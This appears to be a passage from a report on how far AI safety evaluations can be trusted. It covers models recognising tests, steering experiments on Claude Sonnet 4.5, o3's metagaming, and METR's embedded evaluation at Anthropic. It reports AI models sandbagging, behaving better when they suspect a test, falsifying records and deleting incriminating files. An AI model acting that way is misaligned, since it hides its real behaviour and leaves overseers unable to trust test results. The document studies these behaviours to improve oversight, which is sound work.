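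These laws make outright lies riskier, but they address few of the problems described here. California exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably cover an honest mistake about how it ran a test. Prosecuting a company for calling a revision a "clarification" would be hard, and a ban on false statements does not cover a failure to run a test. Vague claims are also harder to check than precise ones. If a developer writes that its model attacked a planted target in none of 400 attempts, investigators can compare that with the company's logs, but they would struggle to disprove a claim that the model is "better aligned" than the last one.

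## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models: systems that recognise a test

A complete and accurate system card can still mislead readers if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It matters for the fifth condition, that a model's behaviour does not depend on whether it is being tested. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described a model that often remarked on being tested, and experiments on how much this recognition affected its behaviour.

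### What Sonnet 4.5 said and did

Anthropic tests its models' behaviour with an automated auditor, an AI model that invents a situation and plays the people and computer systems in it. In about 13% of these transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused to go along or voiced suspicion of the set-up. In one, the simulated user repeatedly stated a strong political opinion and reversed it as soon as the model raised a nuance. The model replied that people do not change their minds this way and that it thought the user was testing it.

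Outside evaluators found higher rates with their own scenarios. AISI counted unprompted remarks about being tested in 16.6% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research counted unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. But Sonnet 4.5 did only about as well as earlier models when AISI asked it to tell tests from real use. It may have become more likely to mention tests without becoming better at recognising them.

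Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it might be in a test, which made its good results harder to interpret. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts that gave the model a chance to do things such as blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a user for a crime, and it acted deceptively only twice. Apollo saw no strategic deception from it, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases. But Apollo also found that, in at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate of deception.

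Anthropic's researchers could go further because they had access to the model's internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one direction, the researchers recorded the numbers after the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the numbers after "The following is a real scenario". They collected fourteen directions by this and other methods. While the model worked on a task, they shifted its numbers in the opposite direction, which should make it less likely to treat the task as a test.

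The table gives the results for three sets of scenarios. Misaligned actions are harmful ones such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, awareness inhibited | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
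| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | At most a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

In the temptation scenarios, inhibiting any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often, but inhibiting only some of them led to misaligned actions. Pushing the model equally hard along ten random directions produced no misaligned actions, so the disturbance alone does not explain the change. The 8–9% rate is the highest of fourteen results, so chance may have inflated it slightly, as happens when a developer picks the best of many Arena scores. Even so, zero misaligned actions in 100 prompts would normally be evidence against a rate above about 3%, and the altered model exceeded that rate on the same prompts.

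Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 avoids misaligned behaviour partly because it recognises tests. Recognition cannot explain the whole improvement, since the altered model still did no worse than Sonnet 4. The 8–9% figure is also not an estimate of how often the ordinary model would misbehave in real use. In one transcript, the altered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually precedes such an action, and Anthropic suggests the intervention may have impaired its thinking.

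### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it does not suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspects nothing in real use, its true rate of misbehaviour there is 1%. Calling this rate *m* and the share of tests the model recognises *r*, the tests will show

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *m*

If a model's true rate of a behaviour is 1%, but it recognises 90% of tests and never shows the behaviour in those, the measured rate is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind reduces the random error but doesn't correct this underestimate.

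| Tests | Typical number of failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05 to 0.18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094 to 0.106% |

After 100 tests, the interval is still wide enough to include the true rate of 1%. After 10,000 it excludes the true rate, and after a million the estimate is very precise but still wrong. More tests don't correct this error because the interval accounts only for chance, and the error has a different cause.

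Evaluators could correct the result by dividing it by 1 − *r* if they knew *r* accurately. A measured rate of 0.1% implies a true rate of 0.5% if the model recognises 80% of tests, and 2% if it recognises 95%. They could also discard every test in which the model says it is being tested. But if the model recognised 900 of 1,000 tests and said so in only half of those, 550 tests would remain, with one expected failure among them, and the measured rate would rise only to 0.18%.

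Tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave worse if it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The 12% attack rate that AISI recorded for GPT-6 Astra may therefore be higher than the rate in real use.

### Awareness that a model does not mention

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks about tests can miss this ability. Another way to measure it is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Li and colleagues report that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

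Li and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, improved on this method. They found that a set of questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of twenty. On 746 transcripts, twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

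The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly. Li and colleagues write that nobody has tested this assumption, and a model with something to hide would have a reason to answer falsely.

Researchers with access to a model's internal state can look for signs that it recognises a test without asking it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and found an internal signal in each that separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. These low correlations are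 weaker evidence of a disconnect than they seem, because all the prompts in that comparison came from one test of honesty and almost all the answers scored zero, which left little variation to predict. Still, the results don't support treating the absence of such signs in a model's answers as evidence that it hasn't recognised a test.

A model's awareness of being tested can also change during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in a September 2025 study of OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives further results. During one stretch of training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training was meant to improve capabilities, included no alignment exercises and came before any safety training. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

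Later training made the problem harder to see. In one test, o3 had a strong incentive to falsify records of values above a permitted limit. At the end of capability training, it falsified them in 95.2% of cases, and in 54.9% its reasoning considered how it might be graded or monitored. In the released model, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing such thoughts down. Someone who saw only the released model would not know to ask, which is one argument for giving outside evaluators access during training.

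### Why recognition might change behaviour

The most worrying explanation is that a model has aims of its own and deliberately hides them from its testers. Some results show that models consider the consequences of their scores. Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately did worse on a test when there were clues that a high score would cause it to lose abilities. In a similar test of o3, awareness of being tested rose during training when a high score would stop the model's release, but not when a low score would.

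Other evidence counts against concealment in Sonnet 4.5. The model openly said when it suspected a test, which would be odd if it were trying to hide something. When Anthropic inhibited its awareness of being tested in longer audits, it became more willing to follow harmful instructions but did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one scenario, it continued to maximise a mine's output after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. This is serious misconduct, but it looks more like obedience than a secret plan. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model that successfully concealed its aims would leave few traces in a transcript.

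Training may instead have taught the model to be careful in artificial settings. Anthropic suspects that the model's remarks about being tested are related to its safety training, which Anthropic had expanded to include situations broadly like some of the tests. Similar remarks appeared in the training exercises. An internal signal for "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger on test prompts during training, and inhibiting it made the model behave worse. Anthropic notes that the model need not be deceptive to act this way, since recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

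This kind of learned caution could explain why the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but a model can recognise a test without safety training. Awareness of being tested rose in o3 before safety training began. Heidari and colleagues also found a weaker form of the internal signal in two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

Another possibility is that the model was responding sensibly to an implausible story. Anthropic says that the tests the model remarked on were generally ones that a human reader would also have found very odd, and that many less obvious tests never prompted a remark. This explains the model's suspicion well, but it is a weaker explanation for some of the good behaviour. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the normal model refused to delete them and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers inhibited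 its awareness of being tested.

For Sonnet 4.5, the evidence fits learned caution and sensible suspicion better than concealment. The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to fix, but less to someone predicting how the model will behave in use, because under all three explanations some of the good behaviour may depend on cues that a real situation lacks. There is also evidence of real improvement. The model showed no misconduct in the financial-crime scenarios, even when its awareness of being tested was inhibited. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved on tests that looked just like ordinary use, where it could not have known it was being tested.

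### Newer models

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also recognised scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime as tests. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because it expected the model to recognise the tests even when it didn't say so, and did not trust that the model would behave the same way in a real emergency. Withholding the numbers avoided false reassurance but left readers without a measurement of some of the most serious behaviour.

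Models have continued to recognise tests in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal state largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises an experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in which inhibiting the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or the pursuit of power. The altered model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

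It can be hard to establish whether newer models are more aware of being tested. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 voiced more of this awareness than the models just before it, although results from one of its own auditing tools suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness, partly because monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down.

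GPT-6 Astra presents the same difficulty. The news publication Transformer reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows. This also weakens the finding that Astra never attacked a planted target. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of those attempts. It may have done so in the others without writing it down.

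Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Anthropic first responded by making its scenarios more realistic, adding a filter that rejects some of the auditor's least plausible messages. Sonnet 4.5's awareness scores were about 25% higher without the filter, so the filter helped but left most of the awareness in place. A drop in spoken awareness is also hard to interpret, because the filter may remove the oddities that the model remarks on but leave subtler cues that it still detects.

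Another approach is to start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then looks for twenty kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers applied the method to four versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations in total.

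Tests built from real conversations were much harder to recognise than traditional tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.12% of those built from real conversations and 5.38% of those from actual use. Many of the traditional tests had obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The earlier calculation's assumption that a model recognises 90% of tests is therefore not extreme, although a model may recognise fewer when nobody asks it to.

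The method also produces forecasts that OpenAI can check after release. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, it correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It predicted exact rates less well. In one behaviour, called calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

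Williams and colleagues blame most of the largest errors on differences between the test software and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. Agents are harder to test this way because their work depends on files and outside services that change. The researchers gave a simulator the original code and records of earlier tool use, and another model could then barely tell the simulator's output from real sessions.

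Neither improvement helps much with failures so rare that even simulating a million conversations would probably miss them. Old conversations also cannot contain requests that people will make only once a new model has new abilities.

Tests that reuse real conversations can also contain cues that they are tests. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seemed depended partly on which model had originally written it, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which OpenAI can do more easily than an outside evaluator. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In OpenAI's tests, forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

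### Checking internal states and real use

Measuring internal states helps with tests that a model can still recognise. It could show that a model treats a scenario as fictional even when the model does not say so, and researchers can use inhibition to estimate how much this affects its behaviour. But the measurements are still crude. The signals that Anthropic identified in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 predicted only weakly which individual runs would go wrong. The researchers also could not rule out that their directions mixed recognition of a test with ethical behaviour, in which case inhibiting one would also weaken the other. Outsiders usually cannot make these measurements on companies' closed models.

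Developers can also compare test results with ordinary use. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had staff use several versions for programming and ran an automated monitor on about 10% of the model's actions. The monitor very rarely found security-sensitive mistakes, such as code with weaker protection than intended. In the cases it caught, the model had not tried to hide what it did, and such behaviour was no more common than with earlier models. Anthropic also saw no large differences between behaviour in tests, training and trial use.

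This is good evidence about everyday programming. It is weaker evidence about the situations that worried the testers, because office work seldom gives a model a chance to delete evidence or blackmail an executive. A model that behaved badly only in such situations could pass months of trial use. Recognising signs of a test may also affect how models behave in real use, though probably only slightly. Counting only what the models wrote down, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of its staff's conversations with its coding agent.

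## METR at Anthropic in 2026: evaluators who see what the public cannot

AI companies hold evidence that outsiders seldom see, such as test scores for unreleased models and records of how staff use them. In 2026, some companies began to show this evidence to embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as an employee. These evaluators can check claims that the public cannot, but the public has to judge the evaluators without seeing everything they saw.

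OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal work. Apollo Research argued that testing finished models could not have caught the incident. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

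### The terms of access

Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company writes that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to study that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

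Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions before publication. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

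Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object in public | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

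SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from a first-tier evaluator is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Chatbot Arena's private tests have the same weakness, since a developer can withdraw a variant that scores badly. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

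The companies offered these terms only after negotiation. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic later became more open. The companies and evaluators disagreed mainly about information that a company considers a trade secret but an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Like those inspectors, METR works closely with the company day to day, but it does so at Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank inspectors get their authority from the regulator and the bank cannot send them away.

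On 16 November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Critics said the agreements fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. In an earlier three-week exercise, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions.

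### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed product of such access so far. The project began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the development of its next models. If so, dangerous abilities could appear much sooner than people expect from past progress.

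The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied a wide range of internal data:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of training compute (the computing power used to train models) and of gains in efficiency
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
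- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents
- staff surveys about how much AI helped them
- internal forecasts, and documents about research that AI had done on its own

Two Anthropic researchers also spent substantial time collecting data and discussing it with METR, which believes nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring this kind of acceleration. However, Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR could compare internal records with one another, but it produced no scores of its own to compare with Anthropic's.

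METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Most but not all of the team agreed with the central estimate.

### How METR calculated the acceleration

The public part of the case rests mainly on a benchmark index. Anthropic maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks and was designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained points before and after October 2025:

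acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out METR's choice of which models to include. It also leaves out assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When METR changed the assumed spread of difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's time horizons similarly depend on the choice of curve.

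The earlier rate matters as much as the recent one, because a slow start also produces a high ratio. Suppose a company gained 10 points a year and now gains 19, an acceleration of 1.9. If 13 points would have been normal in the earlier period, the acceleration is only about 1.5. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

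Inside access made the clearest difference to the data on recent models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, to put unreleased and public models on the same timeline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. They also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Someone following only public releases could still have argued that Anthropic had made one unusually large advance and then returned to its old rate.

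### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic is improving its models faster, but this does not show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor.

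Staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

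Being 12 times faster at one's own work need not make the whole company 12 times faster. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait days for a training run. If AI makes a share *f* of the research process 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall gain is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12)

The overall pace doubles if *f*, the share of the process that AI speeds up, is about 55%. It rises to 1.3 times the old rate if *f* is about 25%, and to 3 times if *f* is about 73%. Even if the staff estimated their own gains correctly, the polls are therefore compatible with METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3, and can't narrow it unless somebody also measures *f*.

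For now, Anthropic gains speed mainly from people using AI as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might do so soon. METR also saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

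### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For this project, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state which findings depended on that material. A table in the public version lists the kinds of evidence METR could not discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

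METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. This is partly because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. If a report withholds a plain fact, such as a headcount, readers only have to trust that the evaluator copied it correctly. When the evidence has several reasonable interpretations, they also have to trust the evaluator's choice of interpretation, and METR's own staff did not fully agree on that choice.

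Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought the company had made the right decision, and said it was still weighing the pros and cons and would soon publish its own analysis.

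The safety argument is reasonable for training methods that a competitor could copy. It is harder to assess for summary measures and forecasts, because readers do not know how much these would reveal. Commercial and safety reasons favour hiding much of the same material, so an outsider cannot tell which led to a particular redaction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a strong commercial reason for secrecy. But it did not suppress the main conclusion, a doubling of speed, even though this was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

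Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggests that the US Congress ask to see the full version and subpoena Anthropic. That would let a second group check METR's reading without giving the details to competitors. It would not help independent scientists unless Congress published what it received.

Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it. A report that covered only completed checks would have given the impression that nobody had planned this one.

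The October terms for embedded evaluators allow only narrowly defined redactions, so METR's later reports may contain more evidence, depending on how Anthropic defines the redaction categories. Anthropic's October announcement lists information about compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive material, and much of the evidence in METR's assessment was of that kind.

### Anthropic's risk reports

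METR had already done a narrower check of Anthropic's reasoning. It reviewed the sections on automated research in Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports, the published documents in which Anthropic argues for its conclusions about how dangerous its models are.

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Much of its criticism concerned a staff survey about the use of the model. METR said the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Its earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility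 that AI could create danger by greatly speeding up research, even before it could do all of the work.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed most of what the review contained. Jacovi and Miller's requirement for justified trust applies to arguments as well as to models. If the same weak survey could have supported a reassuring conclusion about a dangerous model, it was poor evidence that this one was safe.

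The February report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other projects. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out, so its agreement does not imply approval of what Anthropic withheld.

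METR received both the public version and a private version of the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Brinsa explains that Anthropic described the speed-up from AI differently in the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration behind one leading indicator and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more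 informative than "less than two".

The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. But only the public wording set a firm upper limit. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes herself as a reader of the assessment. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she says she thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

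This is the best evidence so far that inside access improves public information. No outsider could have known that the private version was less certain, so none was likely to contradict Anthropic. The correction was slow, however. METR published its review on 5 November, more than two months after the August report, and by then Anthropic had finished training newer models. Even an accurate review of the July models can therefore come too late to affect how the company uses the newer ones.

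### How independent METR is

Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than most auditors, since a company normally pays for its own audit. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading ones. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use from AI companies. At Anthropic, it used this mostly for data analysis.

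Staff also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. During the Anthropic project, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed the conflict and had a colleague who did not share it review that person's work. These were sensible precautions, but they dealt with one known case. AI laboratories often want to hire the people best qualified to evaluate them, so the problem will recur.

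METR depends on companies most heavily for access. It carried out twelve of the fifteen model evaluations on its list in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine closed models, and even more so to see internal records. METR notes in the Anthropic assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

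METR criticised the redactions and contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own progress. These are good signs, because an evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would have done neither. But readers cannot see what an evaluator chose not to ask for, or which sentences it softened before anyone else read them. Publishing the terms of access and the list of refused requests would make some of this restraint easier to detect.

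The companies also choose their evaluators. Experts cited by NDTV consider this a threat to independence, and it can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. If competent groups differ in how readily they see danger, a company can get reassuring reports without pressuring anyone by always inviting the least worried group. Picking the best of 27 leaderboard scores inflates the result in the same way.

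Even an honest evaluator with good access cannot count on catching deliberate deception. After reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage in 2025, METR wrote that its own practices at the time would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, then or in 2026. But METR's findings depend on what a largely cooperative company allowed it to see, and the same methods might fail at a company with more to hide.

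### Evidence and certification

Certification could spare readers from interpreting a long report that lacks its central evidence. If the certifying body also assigned the evaluator and set the questions, a company could no longer choose a friendly reviewer or drop an inconvenient check.

The main obstacle is the lack of an adequate standard for the most serious risk, which is that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra (2026), giving her own views and not METR's, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A certificate issued under these conditions would mainly show that a company had kept the promises it chose to make.

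Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about a risk, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She gives several reasons for publication. Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, need the details before they can contribute to a standard. Publication also lets others evaluate the evaluators, because a weak investigation is easier to recognise when its evidence is public.

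Under this approach, readers still have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they can form their own opinion on hard questions of interpretation. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close. She writes that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. METR says that its Anthropic assessment was not this transparent. Even with the same evaluator, how well readers can judge the findings for themselves can vary greatly with what the company lets the evaluator publish.

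Access is also of little use to an evaluator who does not know what to look for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. But her point about repeatable tests is sound. Interviews and internal records are weak in this respect because a second team could not examine them without being given access too.

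The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. It also wants evaluators to examine how much AI is speeding up research at each company, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and what internal incidents reveal about a model's tendencies. Incidents are especially useful because models often recognise prepared tests. But METR warns that training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour, so fewer incidents would not be enough to show that a model had improved.

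Some of these rules are already precise enough for an outside body to certify compliance. It could confirm that an evaluator chose its own questions, spoke to staff in private, and disclosed every refused request and every redaction. The certificate would show whether the company could have shaped the evaluator's findings, though not whether the model is safe. Readers now have to work out the company's influence from the evaluator's own account.
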